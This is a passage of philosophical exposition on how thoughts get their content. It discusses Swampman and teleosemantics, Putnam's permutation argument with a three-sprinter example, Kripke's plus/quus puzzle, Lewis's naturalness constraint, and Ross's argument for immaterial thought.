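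- Some states serve as steps towards others, as when the brain detects edges before shapes.
- Learning adjusts the responses.

An animal with one of these features will probably have the others, and Papineau thinks the reason is that similar pressures shaped them all.

This answers Schulte's objection as he stated it. The make-up of Davidson's brain explains why *he* has the five features, but not why they occur together in frogs, monkeys and people. Papineau requires the nature of a kind to explain only why the features occur together across these cases, and a common history of selection can explain that.

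The doubtful step in Papineau's argument is from why a kind's features occur together to what something needs in order to belong to the kind. Suppose a storm produced an exact duplicate of a swallow, and the duplicate lived by catching insects in the air. Papineau's account implies that it would not be an aerial insectivore, which is hard to believe. His account gives a better result for *Moby Dick*, since a page that monkeys typed by chance would not be a copy of Melville's, even if every letter matched. So an opponent can accept everything Papineau says about why representation is common among animals and still ask why Swampman is more like the page than the bird.

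Rama (2024) makes a similar complaint to Schulte's in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*. Human hands also evolved by natural selection but represent nothing, so evolution cannot be what distinguishes a belief from a hand. Rama thinks the difference must lie in how the two work now. But evolution is only part of Millikan's and Papineau's theories. They also require one part that produces states and another that uses them, and a hand has no such arrangement. Swampman does have it, though, so this reply makes it harder to explain why he would also need a history to represent anything. Rama would still keep a role for history, but would replace the history of populations with an account of how the development of organisms has changed along a lineage.

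### Millikan on kinds and on reference

Millikan recognises that the dispute might be merely verbal. She recalls William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps its belly towards him. Whether he has gone round the squirrel depends only on what "going round" means. Thinkers normally have both a history and certain present dispositions. If Swampman has only the dispositions, perhaps we can decide for ourselves whether to call what it does "thinking".

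Millikan's first reason for denying this also concerns kinds. She calls a group a real kind if what is true of some members is a good guide to the others, and not by accident. Swampman and Davidson belong to one such kind because they have the same inner structure, so one could learn from Swampman that Davidson speaks French with an accent. The reader and Davidson belong to another, the human species, because human beings copy their genes from a common stock. But no real kind contains both the reader and Swampman, except perhaps *physical object*, so in her view human psychology does not apply to Swampman.

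Millikan considers the obvious objection that we can infer facts about Swampman from facts about humans. Humans salivate, so Davidson probably does, and if he does, so does his replica. She accepts this inference but says that its conclusion follows by logic alone, with no causal connection between humans in general and Swampman. She is right, but psychologists who treated Swampman as human would still predict its behaviour as well as they had predicted Davidson's. Her argument shows that their success would depend on a coincidence, but it leaves open whether Swampman thinks.

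Her second reason bears more directly on reference. Suppose someone says that Swampman can think about Davidson's wife because of how it is now disposed to respond to her. Its actual encounters will not settle whom it is thinking about, because it will sometimes make mistakes. For example, it may see her sister Elise in the garden and respond in the same way. It may also never encounter some of the things it seems to think about, such as molybdenum. So the theory must also include possible encounters that never happen.

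Millikan then asks which possible encounters count. If all of them do, they include encounters where the wife wears a perfect disguise or Swampman visits a park full of mechanical rabbits. Limiting the encounters to things that actually exist does not help much, since the wife may have a lookalike in Australia. If Swampman's eyesight is poor, someone must also decide whether it gets glasses in these encounters and, if it does, why it should not also get a telescope or an electron microscope.

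The natural answer, that only normal conditions count, does not work for Swampman. Conditions are normal for a species or for an individual, and Swampman belongs to no species and has never been in any conditions before. For Davidson, we can at least look at the circumstances in which he learned to recognise his wife. Millikan concludes that if Davidson's thoughts refer to anything, they must do so partly because of their history.

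Fodor tried to avoid relying on normal conditions by asking which causal links depend on which, but he too had to say which encounters were possible. Aydede's examples of the taboo and the alien spaceship showed how arbitrary the answer could be. Millikan's argument here is therefore stronger than her argument about kinds. It still leaves room for an intermediate view, on which Swampman's thoughts have content, but less definite content than Davidson's. A thought that would apply equally to the wife and her lookalike is not about the wife in particular, but it might still represent a person of a certain appearance. As Millikan says, she has put the burden of proof on others but has not shown that nobody could choose the right encounters without history.

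### Content soon after creation

Lalor accepts that content requires a history but thinks a very short one is enough. Suppose Davidson was about to wave away a fly when the lightning struck, and Swampman begins the same movement. If a fly is buzzing around it, Swampman follows the fly with its eyes and keeps waving. Lalor argues that the states controlling its hand do not represent the fly at first but come to do so within moments, because feedback from the fly helps sustain them. He therefore denies premise 2 of the argument about norms, since feedback soon supplies the standards that Swampman lacks at first.

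Other thoughts take longer to acquire a reference. If Swampman is looking for a beech tree and asks a passer-by where to find one, it can pick up the word's reference from the answer, as on Kripke's account. Lalor suggests that its search may be about beeches even earlier, as soon as it gets useful feedback from things such as signs and encyclopedias. But if something kept moving Swampman instantly from planet to planet, each with its own species of fly, its states would represent none of these species, because it would never stay on any planet long enough.

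A moment's feedback explains why Swampman keeps waving, but it may not explain why it still has the mechanism that makes it wave. Its brain was already organised for following flies, and would probably have stayed that way for some time if there had been no fly. Shea's theory avoids this problem by counting behaviour that has helped keep a creature alive, but it implies that Swampman would have its first thoughts later. Lalor says that Millikan and Neander would reject both accounts, because they think that learning depends on capacities that evolution supplied. On their view, Swampman could only behave as if it were learning.

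### Functions without a past

If functions depended on the present, Swampman could have thoughts at once. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) proposes keeping functions but replacing the historical account of them. Hundertmark (2023) explains in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that, for Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which is roughly its success in passing on genes, including those it shares with relatives. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping because pumping would contribute to the organism's fitness.

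Nanay applies this only to the states that immediately guide action. To pick up a cup, a person has to represent its location, size and weight. A state represents these properties if carrying information about them would contribute to the person's fitness. Timothy Schroeder's theory relies instead on regulation. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, and on his view some brain systems similarly correct a state whenever it fails to match the world. The state then has the function of matching the world.

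Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma. They require part of the brain to be disposed to correct a state or make good use of it, and whether it is so disposed depends on its surroundings. If the actual surroundings count, content is too easy to lose. In total darkness the visual system can't correct anything, so on Schroeder's theory a person's visual images would stop representing. An animal that is kept in a sheltered enclosure and bred artificially may be unable to do anything that improves its fitness. On Nanay's theory, its movements would no longer be guided by representations and would not be actions.

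The theorist could say instead that only standard conditions count. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because it would dissolve in water under standard conditions, which do not include the film. But for part of a brain, standard conditions include healthy eyes, working muscles and a suitable environment. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible way to define "healthy" and "suitable" is by what the whole system evolved to do. The theory would then depend on history after all, and Swampman would again have no thoughts.

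The first half of the dilemma is convincing. The second half is more a challenge than a proof, since the sugar cube didn't need a designer to have standard conditions, and someone may find a way to specify such conditions for brains. Hundertmark allows for this but points out that defenders of these theories have to supply the specification. Nanay's formula has a smaller problem. Inclusive fitness depends partly on relatives, and being related depends on ancestry, so Nanay's account may always have depended partly on history.

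### If the replica has experiences

Many philosophers find it plausible that whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on what is going on inside them at that moment. If so, Swampman has experiences as soon as it exists, assuming that Davidson had them. If Swampman has a sensation of red, then it presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, and this looks like a representation.

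Dretske replied that consciousness itself depends on history, so Swampman has no experiences. Neander, and more recently Papineau, deny that experiences require states with content. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mentions another option, that things do seem a certain way to Swampman but these seemings are neither true nor false. All three options are hard to accept. On Dretske's view, Swampman could burn its hand and scream without feeling anything, and on Neander's, it could have a sensation of red without anything seeming red to it.

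Peters argues that Dretske's option also threatens the idea that consciousness affects what animals do. If conscious experience is a kind of representation, and representation needs a history of selection, then the first animal with a new kind of experience-like state was not conscious of anything. Its offspring were conscious, but they behaved the same way. Michael Tye once suggested that creatures without a history can have experiences if their states help them do well in their environment. Peters objects with the example of an animal that flees from a harmless slithering creature. The animal's state does it no good, so on Tye's proposal the state has no content and the animal has no experience. If the slithering creatures then catch a disease that would kill the animal, fleeing becomes useful and the animal becomes conscious, although nothing in its brain has changed.

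Peters's objection is less decisive about content than about experience. Twin Earth already suggests that what a state represents can depend on things outside the animal, so that conclusion is not absurd. It is much harder to accept that whether an animal feels anything could depend on whether another species has fallen ill. Someone who thinks experience is a kind of representation must therefore either accept this or grant that Swampman has at least some representations.

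### What a missing past can test

If Davidson had thoughts just before the lightning struck and Swampman has none, then claim (b) is false. But (b) could still be false if Swampman has thoughts from the beginning, because those thoughts might depend on its present surroundings. Two Swampmen, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, might match exactly and still refer to different liquids. A defender of (b) would have to show that Swampman's thoughts have the same content as Davidson's, and most people who grant it thoughts deny this of its thoughts about Davidson's friends and past.

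Neither verdict counts against claim (c), that all the physical facts about the world together fix content. Davidson said that he and his replica differ "even in the physical world", because their causal histories are different. Those histories are made up of physical events, including a lightning strike, a childhood and a million years of selection. Refuting (c) would take two worlds with the same physical past but different content, and Davidson's story doesn't include such a pair.

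## Rival interpretations that fit all the facts

When all the physical facts fit two interpretations of a person's words equally well, philosophers call the reference of those words indeterminate. Comparing duplicates such as Davidson and Swampman cannot show whether reference is indeterminate in this sense. Quine, Putnam and Kripke each gave an argument that the reference of ordinary words is indeterminate.

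In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist studying a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, and "gavagai" might refer to those. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But someone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate the native word for "is the same as" as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the answers will then fit both translations. Quine concludes that nothing settles which translation is right. Devitt (1997), in *On Determining Reference*, finds this convincing if the only facts that bear on meaning are speakers' dispositions to accept and reject sentences, but says Quine never justified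 that assumption. Besides what speakers say, physical facts include what happens inside their heads and how it came about.

### Permuting three sprinters

Putnam's argument starts from a fact about logic and does not rely on Quine's assumption. A very small example can show this fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* introduces the subject with three sprinters, Usain Bolt, Justin Gatlin and Asafa Powell. Suppose a language contains their names, the predicate "is Jamaican", and the predicate "is faster than", which compares their best times over 100 metres. Bolt and Powell are Jamaican, and Gatlin is American. Bolt is the fastest, followed by Powell and then Gatlin.

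A permutation sends each object in a collection to an object in the same collection, with no two sent to the same one. For example, one permutation sends Bolt to Gatlin, Gatlin to Powell and Powell to Bolt, and we can change what every expression refers to accordingly.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
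| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "is Jamaican" | Bolt, Powell | Gatlin, Bolt |
| "is faster than" | Bolt–Powell, Bolt–Gatlin, Powell–Gatlin | Gatlin–Bolt, Gatlin–Powell, Bolt–Powell |

"Bolt is Jamaican" is true on the ordinary interpretation. It is still true on the permuted one, because "Bolt" now refers to Gatlin and "is Jamaican" now applies to him. "Gatlin is Jamaican" is still false, because "Gatlin" now refers to Powell and the predicate no longer applies to him. "Bolt is faster than Gatlin" remains true because it now relates Gatlin to Powell, a pair on the new list. "Gatlin is faster than Powell" remains false because it now relates Powell to Bolt, a pair that is not on the list. General sentences also keep their truth values. "Every Jamaican is faster than someone who is not Jamaican" remains true because "is Jamaican" now applies only to Gatlin and Bolt, and both stand in the new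 relation to Powell.

The result is general. Let an interpretation I assign an object I(a) to each name a, and a set I(P) of objects, pairs or longer sequences to each predicate P. For any permutation π, define a second interpretation J as follows:

- J(a) = π(I(a)).
- J(P) contains the sequence π(d₁), …, π(dₙ) exactly when I(P) contains d₁, …, dₙ.

Every sentence in a language with the grammar of standard logic then has the same truth value on J as on I. For simple sentences, this follows from the definition. Sentences built with "not" and "and" also keep their truth values, which depend only on the truth values of their parts. The same holds for "every" and "some" because π maps the collection of objects onto the whole collection. Three objects have six permutations, counting the one that leaves everything in place, and ten have 3,628,800.

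So far the two interpretations agree only about what is actually true, and they might disagree if the facts had been different. *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics* (Abbott and Hauser, 1995) describes a 1981 example in which Putnam rules this out. He defined a predicate "cat\*" that applies to cherries in any possible world where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. In a world where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, it applies to cats. "Mat\*" applies to trees in the first kind of world and to mats in the second. Under these definitions, "a cat\* is on a mat\*" is true in exactly the possible worlds where "a cat is on a mat" is true, even though cats\* are cherries in the actual world.

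Abbott and Hauser point out that everyday sentences can have the same truth conditions even though their corresponding words differ in meaning, as with "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim". Such cases are harmless because other sentences show that "taller" and "shorter" stand for different relations. Putnam's construction reinterprets words throughout the language, so no other sentence reveals the changes.

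### Just more theory

The natural reply is that the permuted interpretation ignores causes. The name "Bolt" refers to Bolt because a chain of use connects it with him and not with Gatlin. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, had already answered that how "causes" comes to refer to one particular relation is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" comes to refer to cats. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, wrote that to add a causal theory of reference to everything else people believe "is just adding more theory", a phrase that gave the argument its name.

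To see what he meant, we can add the three names themselves to the collection of objects, along with the predicate "is the source of". On the ordinary interpretation, this predicate relates Bolt to the name "Bolt", and each of the other men to his own name. If we now permute the men as before but leave the names where they are, the predicate relates Gatlin to the name "Bolt", so the sentence "Bolt is the source of the name 'Bolt'" remains true. "Every name refers to its source" also remains true, because the permutation changes "refers to" in the same way. The permuted interpretation therefore makes the causal theory true, along with everything else that was true before.

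*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) explains why someone might think that an interpretation only has to make people's beliefs true. A detective can use a description to introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to things. If someone tries to introduce every word in the language this way at once, there are no words with a settled reference to use in the descriptions. The only requirement on an interpretation is then that it make the whole theory true, and such an interpretation exists for almost any world with enough objects in it. Lewis credits the mathematician Max Newman with making essentially this argument against Bertrand Russell in 1928.

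Putnam argued that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory, one that passed every test anyone could ever make, might be false. Some interpretation would make the theory true, and on his view nothing could show that this interpretation was wrong. He argued that even if words for observable things kept their usual reference, the reference of theoretical words would still vary between interpretations. If only sensations were held constant, the reference of "cat" and "dog" would vary too. Lewis calls Putnam's conclusion about ideal theories incredible and infers that something besides the truth of people's beliefs must constrain reference, even if nobody yet knows what.

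Lewis and Devitt make the same objection to the "just more theory" argument. A causal theorist requires that a word's referent really be its source, not that sentences about causation come true on the right interpretation. Gatlin is not the source of the name "Bolt", and reinterpreting the word "source" would not change that, just as reinterpreting "enzyme" would not change how stomach enzymes digest a meal.

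Lewis concedes that this will not end the argument, because a sceptic can always ask how the words of the reply refer, and any answer will use more words. But the reply could still be correct, and its words could refer because of the constraint it describes. As Lewis puts it, "Truth is one thing, winning disputations is another." He also thinks Putnam's argument comes from a deeper idea, that people make a theory of reference true by deciding how their words will refer. Putnam had written, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." If that were so, any constraint would be one more thing that people say. Lewis answers that people don't decide what determines reference, just as they don't decide by their thoughts alone what "elm" refers to.

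This answer seems right. Even if Putnam's argument had worked, it would not have counted against physicalism in particular. Lewis notes that supernaturally "grasping" or "intuiting" a cat would fix reference no better than seeing one, since "grasps" could be reinterpreted as easily as "causes". Putnam's own solution was to explain understanding as knowing how to verify sentences, in which case he thought it trivial that "cat" refers to cats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he eventually rejected the argument.

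Devitt later decided that his causal reply had been incomplete. Causal relations are everywhere, so if one connects "cat" with cats, a more roundabout one will connect it with dogs. Devitt answers that the relation to cats is special because it helps explain what people do. Suppose a woman sees the cat Nana, thinks that she loves that cat, and strokes her. The fact that the thought is about Nana helps explain both why the woman had it and why she stroked Nana. An interpretation on which the thought is about the dog next door explains neither.

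Putnam objected that a cat's being on a mat and a cat\*'s being on a mat\* are the same event, and so must have the same causes and effects. Devitt finds this very hard to accept. Even if it were true, he adds, it would not follow that cats have the same causal relations as cats\*, which are in fact cherries.

Causes and actions therefore exclude the permuted interpretation of the sprinters' names. They do much less to settle what "gavagai" refers to, because whoever strokes a cat also strokes an undetached part of it. Devitt thinks theories based on causal history probably cannot solve this qua problem by themselves. He also admits he has nothing interesting to say against Putnam's claim that people's interests determine which factor counts as the cause. But he replies that if this claim showed that reference has no place in a physicalist picture of the world, it would show the same of everything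 else that psychologists, economists and historians explain causally.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an argument that concerns a single speaker and allows every fact about her to count as evidence, including facts about her mind. Kripke tells the story about himself. Suppose, to change the character, that Clara has never worked out 68 plus 57, and that all the numbers she has ever added were smaller than 57. She answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that in the past she did not mean addition by "plus". She meant quus, which Kripke defines as follows:

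- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57.
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Since 57 is not less than 57, 68 quus 57 is 5. If Clara meant quus, she should have answered 5 to keep using "plus" as she had before. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125. He asks what fact about Clara made it true that she meant addition, so that 125 was the correct answer to the question as she understood it.

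Her past answers cannot do so, because they are finite in number and infinitely many functions agree with addition on any finite list of sums. She may once have given herself a general instruction, such as to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the result. But all the heaps she has counted were small too. The sceptic can suggest that by "count" she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps contained 57 marbles or more, in which case the result is 5. This move resembles Putnam's treatment of "causes", but it is more damaging here, because a causal theorist can appeal to causation itself, whereas Clara's instruction guides her only if it already means something.

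A more promising candidate is what Clara was disposed to say. Before anyone asked, she was already disposed to answer 125, which rules out quus. But her dispositions are also finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that differs from addition only for numbers that long.

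Clara's dispositions also include errors. Suppose she regularly forgets to carry, and would have answered 115 when adding 68 and 57. If "plus" means whatever function matches the answers she is disposed to give, then 115 was the right answer. This is the disjunction problem again, with a wrong sum in place of a fox at dusk. Kripke's main objection is more general: a disposition concerns what Clara *would* say, while the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle what she *ought* to say.

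A defender of dispositions can idealise them by considering what Clara would answer with unlimited time and a much larger brain. Kripke replies that nobody knows what a person with such a brain would do, since she might go mad. The defender can't stipulate that she would carry out her intention to add, because the theory was supposed to explain that intention. Fodor answers that physicists rely on laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if molecules took up no space. This is a fair reply, and it weakens the objection about very long numbers. But physicists can say which features of real gases they are leaving out. To leave out only Clara's lapses, someone must already be able to tell which of her answers are lapses.

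Biological functions might supply that distinction. Millikan used her theory against Kripke's sceptic in 1990, arguing that what an organism is supposed to do can differ from what it is disposed to do and can extend to cases that have never arisen. But a history of selection or learning is also finite, and any past success from following addition also fits some function like quus. Millikan answers that the special clause in such a function played no part in producing that success, so it does not belong in the explanation. This is a good reason to leave the clause out, but it means that the past alone does not fix content. We must also assume that the simpler explanation of the past is the one that determines content.

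Finally, Kripke argues that an experience with its own distinctive quality, like a headache, could not be what makes Clara mean addition. She could not work out what to say about 68 and 57 from a feeling that accompanied the word "plus", and she could have the same feeling while meaning quus. If the experience were a mental picture or a formula, she would still have to apply it, and she could do so in more than one way. Kripke also considers a primitive mental state, unlike any feeling, that simply is the state of meaning addition. He calls this proposal desperate because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many answers. James Ross, whom Feser defends, concludes instead that thinking of addition cannot be a wholly physical process.

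The demand to explain what Clara ought to say may be less serious than Kripke suggests. If "plus" means addition, then 125 is the true answer, and anyone who wants to answer truly ought to give it. Similarly, anyone who wants to obey a road sign that means "stop" has a reason to stop. The meaning itself need not impose any further obligation. On this view, a theory that shows why "plus" means addition also explains why Clara should say 125. The problems of finitude and error remain, and solving either one requires something that selects addition from among its rivals.

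### Charity

Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, defines interpretationism as the view that the best semantic theory fixes the semantic facts. On this view, for "Bolt" to refer to Bolt just is for the best overall theory of the speaker's language to assign Bolt as its referent. The theory is not evidence of some hidden fact about what the word refers to. Interpretationists then have to explain what makes one theory better than another.

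Davidson's answer was charity, the principle that an interpreter should choose the theory on which speakers are mostly right about the things around them, because someone who seems wrong about almost everything has probably been misinterpreted. In 1974 Lewis recommended a broader principle, that an interpreter should as far as possible attribute the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for a person with that life and evidence.

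It is not obvious that charity is a physical fact. The evidence is physical, since it consists of sounds, surroundings and behaviour. But an actual interpreter would have thoughts of her own, and if Clara's meaning depended on them, the theory would face the regress that threatened the claim that pictures represent things *to someone*. Interpretationists avoid this by treating the interpreter as a way of presenting the theory. On their view, Clara's meaning depends on which interpretation would make most of her sentences true, whether or not anyone ever works it out. Lewis's principle also depends on what is reasonable, so a physicalist who adopts it must explain how physical facts determine that.

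In the sprinters' case, counting true sentences can't decide between the interpretations, because the permuted one gives every sentence the truth value it had before. Davidson accepted this. He thought that a theory of meaning should get the truth conditions of whole sentences right, and that if several assignments of reference to words did so, none was better than the others. Williams (2007) regards the same result as a threat to interpretationism, since it would follow that there is no fact about what any individual word refers to. Most people would take that consequence as a reason to reject a theory of reference.

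Charity does count against quus itself, because that interpretation would make Clara's answer of 125 false. But it does not count against a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to read. And if she regularly forgets to carry, a function that matches her mistakes makes more of her answers true than addition does. Lewis's principle can treat those mistakes as lapses if her carrying in other sums shows that she generally knows better. The principle does not help with the very long numbers, because she has no answers there that anyone could judge reasonable.

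### Natural properties

Lewis therefore added a constraint that depends on the referents and not on the speaker, an idea he took from G. H. Merrill. Bits of gold are alike in nature, but the members of most classes are not. Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", for example, applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined by then. On Lewis's view, the more natural a class or property is, the more eligible it is as a referent, other things being equal. The most natural properties are the ones physicists regard as fundamental, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from these.

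*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes the right semantic theory as the one that best balances fitting how people use their language with assigning eligible referents. This balance explains how people could talk about cats long before anyone could talk about quarks. Properties of quarks are more natural, but interpreting "cat" as a word for one of them would fit the word's use extremely badly. Scholars disagree about how much Lewis's theory of meaning depended on naturalness, and *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* defends a position between the usual reading and one that gives it almost no role.

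The sprinters show how fit and naturalness work together. On the permuted interpretation, "is Jamaican" applies to Gatlin and Bolt, the two of the three who have won the Olympic 100 metres. "Is faster than" relates each man to those who won their first title later than he did or never won one. Gatlin first won in 2004 and Bolt in 2008. Being an Olympic champion seems about as natural a property as being Jamaican. If an interpretation only had to get the truth values right to fit, naturalness would give little reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation of this tiny language.

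The Olympic reading fails if an interpretation must also give the right truth values in other possible circumstances. If Gatlin had lost in 2004, "Bolt is Jamaican" would still have been true, but on the Olympic reading it would have been false. For the truth conditions to match the ordinary ones in every possible circumstance, "is Jamaican" has to apply to Gatlin if Bolt is Jamaican, to Powell if Gatlin is, and to Bolt if Powell is. The ordinary interpretation is better because this property is very unnatural: any definition of it seems to need both nationality and a list of particular men.

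Whether naturalness is a physical fact is disputed. Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicalists especially should accept it, since physicists claim to discover which properties are special. This is a good answer about mass and charge, but it does not explain why reference should depend on the length of the chain of definitions linking cats to quarks. No such chain has ever affected a speaker, and a rule that favoured short ones could look like something added to save the theory.

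Williams's version of interpretationism answers that worry. Lewis had argued elsewhere that a scientific theory is simpler the more briefly it can be stated in terms that stand for natural properties. Williams points out that if this is right, it also applies to semantic theories. The permuted theory is then worse for the same reason that a needlessly complicated theory in physics is worse, and no special rule about reference is needed. A physicalist who already believes that some explanations are objectively better, as historical theories of function seem to require, needs no further assumption to prefer the simpler semantic theory.

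Williams also found a weakness in this theory. If the world is complicated enough and the language simple enough, the simplest interpretation that fits may assign words to the wrong things. A definition of a cat in terms of fundamental physics would be enormously long. An interpretation on which all the words in a modest language referred to mathematical objects might be shorter, and the theory would then imply that the speakers were talking about mathematics. A milder form of this problem appeared in the sprinters' language, which had so few words that an accidental rival came close to the ordinary interpretation.

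In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams gives rationality a larger role. On this account, the best interpretation of a thinker is the one on which her beliefs and actions come closest to what she has reason to believe and do, given her experience. This makes meaning depend less on the length of definitions, and it fits the earlier point that attributing thoughts is a way of making sense of people. It also makes facts about reasons part of what fixes content, so whether the theory is physicalist depends on whether physical facts settle what anyone has reason to do. Many philosophers who otherwise accept physicalism doubt that they do.

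Naturalness does little to settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. Lewis conceded in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all. He was prepared to accept this moderate indeterminacy, much as Dennett accepts it about the frog's signal. It is very different from being unable to say whether a word refers to cats or cherries, because the rival interpretations of "gavagai" have a lot in common. Anyone who fetches an undetached rabbit part also fetches a rabbit.

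Quus, which Lewis discussed in 1983, is a better case for his theory. Numbers have no mass or charge, but a definition of quus needs a special clause at 57, and a definition of any function that departs from addition at a higher number needs one there. Addition is therefore the more eligible referent, wherever Clara's dispositions end. Eligibility can also outweigh a slightly better fit, so Clara can mean addition even if she regularly forgets to carry.

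Kripke had already considered simplicity and rejected it. He argued that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact but cannot determine what the fact is, and the sceptic denies that there is one. This would be a good objection to someone who used simplicity as evidence, but it doesn't apply to interpretationism, on which meaning addition consists in being assigned addition by the best theory. The sceptic can still object that Clara did not consult a scale of naturalness before answering, so naturalness cannot have guided her to 125 and cannot justify her in saying it. Lewis can accept this, since on his view nothing in her mind selects addition on its own. But anyone who thinks that meaning addition must involve being guided by addition will conclude that Lewis's account is not an account of meaning.

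### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke's book also contains a very different response, which he attributes to Wittgenstein without quite endorsing it. On this view, no fact about Clara constitutes her meaning addition, but there is still a point in saying that she does. Kripke compares this with David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume found no necessary connection between events but explained why people speak as if there were one. The question is then when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, and how saying so is useful.

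A teacher says that a child has grasped addition once the child's answers agree with the teacher's often enough and the remaining mistakes are of a familiar sort. If the child suddenly answers 5 to a sum such as 68 plus 57, and persists after being corrected, the teacher withdraws the judgment. This practice is useful because people have to rely on one another. A customer who believes that the grocer means addition by "plus" expects the grocer to arrive at the same bill as she would.

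This account handles the problems of finitude and error fairly easily. Nobody has to check infinitely many answers, so the practice does not require a fact that covers them. An answer of 115 is a mistake because other people will reject it, and the person who gave it will usually agree when shown the digit they failed to carry. The account also explains why it is hard to see what error could be for someone considered in isolation, whose only test of an answer is whether it seems right.

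Kripke claims only to say when people may describe one another as meaning addition. He avoids saying that "plus" means whatever function most people's answers fit, because that would be a dispositional theory about a community, and a community is also finite and can also be wrong. This restriction keeps his account consistent but limits what it explains. The teacher judges that the child's answer agrees with hers, and this judgment has content. If something must settle whether Clara means plus or quus, something must also settle whether the teacher's "agrees" means agreement or a variant that allows 125 and 5 to agree when the numbers are large enough.

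Another difficulty is that if there are no facts about what any sentence means, there would seem to be no facts about which sentences are true, since a sentence's truth depends on its meaning as well as on how the world is. That would include the sentences in which Kripke states the sceptic's conclusion. Kripke's Wittgenstein can reply that "it is true that 68 plus 57 is 125" means no more than "68 plus 57 is 125", and that people are entitled to say both. But if "true" and "fact" are used in this modest way, people are equally entitled to say that it is a fact that Clara means addition. The sceptic then has to explain what more substantial kind of fact he was denying, and why anyone should have expected meaning to involve one.

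## Immaterial thought and consciousness as what fixes content

Kripke's sceptic says that no fact about Clara makes her mean addition by "plus" rather than quus. Some philosophers agree that no *physical* fact does, but think she still means addition, so something else about her must settle it. James Ross thought this was an immaterial act of understanding. Others think it is her conscious experience of thinking.

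### A definite form of thought

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues that some thinking has a single definite form, which nothing physical could have. Feser, who defends the argument, sets it out as follows:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. Therefore, no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring a number and reasoning by modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Such thinking is determinate if there is a fact about which of several incompatible functions or rules the thinker is following. Determinacy in this sense has nothing to do with causal determinism or free will. Ross and Feser conclude only that human thinking is not entirely physical. They accept that it has a physical side, such as words and mental images, and Feser says this is why brain damage can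 prevent it.

In support of premise 1, Ross considers someone who works out that four times four is sixteen. To be squaring four, this person must do something that would give the square of any number, including numbers too long to read. They can make mistakes, because adding wrongly is still different from guessing. But getting the right answers is not enough, because a device could give the same answers as addition without adding. Ross imagines one that goes to an address, collects an envelope containing the answer and hands it over unopened.

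Ross's best example is modus ponens. An argument of this form is valid because no argument of the form can have true premises and a false conclusion. The validity of a single argument, given on one occasion, therefore depends on every possible argument of its form. Ross says that the argument would not be valid if nothing settled whether it had this form or an invalid one.

For premise 2, Ross relies on functions like quus. Whatever a calculator does in its lifetime also fits a function that differs from addition only for sums the calculator will never reach. Even infinitely many answers would not settle which function it computes, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on some odd ones. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether the calculator adds. Ross concludes that it does not add ("The machine adds the way puppets walk"), since a process that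 is no more addition than something else is not addition.

Feser emphasises that the argument concerns conceptual thought, not directedness in general. Conceptual thought is the ability to form concepts, combine them into judgments and reason from one judgment to another, and he considers it immaterial. For example, a mental image of a figure with a thousand sides looks much like an image of one with ten thousand, but a geometer can think about one and not the other. On the Aristotelian view Feser shares with Ross, wholly material things can still be directed at something, as a match head is at producing flame and a dog's desire is at food. Plantinga, in *Against Materialism*, makes the much broader claim that no material process could be about anything.

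### Can anyone deny that people add?

A physicalist might reply that people never really add either, and only approximate addition as a door approximates a perfect rectangle. Ross calls the cost of this reply "astronomical", and Feser identifies four problems with it. First, it is wildly implausible. Second, it conflicts with the existence of mathematics and logic, on which the natural sciences depend. Third, it implies that nobody has ever reasoned validly, including the people who argue for it. Fourth, a person has to understand what adding is to deny that anyone adds, and Feser thinks this understanding is already a determinate thought.

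The last point may not show that the denial undermines itself. "Nobody in this room is bald" can be true even if nothing settles exactly how little hair makes someone bald, as long as everyone there has plenty. Similarly, if nothing settles whether "addition" stands for addition or for a function that differs from it only for numbers nobody will ever reach, the sentence "Nobody's thought singles out addition" could be true whichever function the word stands for. The denial is therefore consistent, but it is still hard to believe because it implies that nothing settles what mathematicians mean when they prove something about all numbers.

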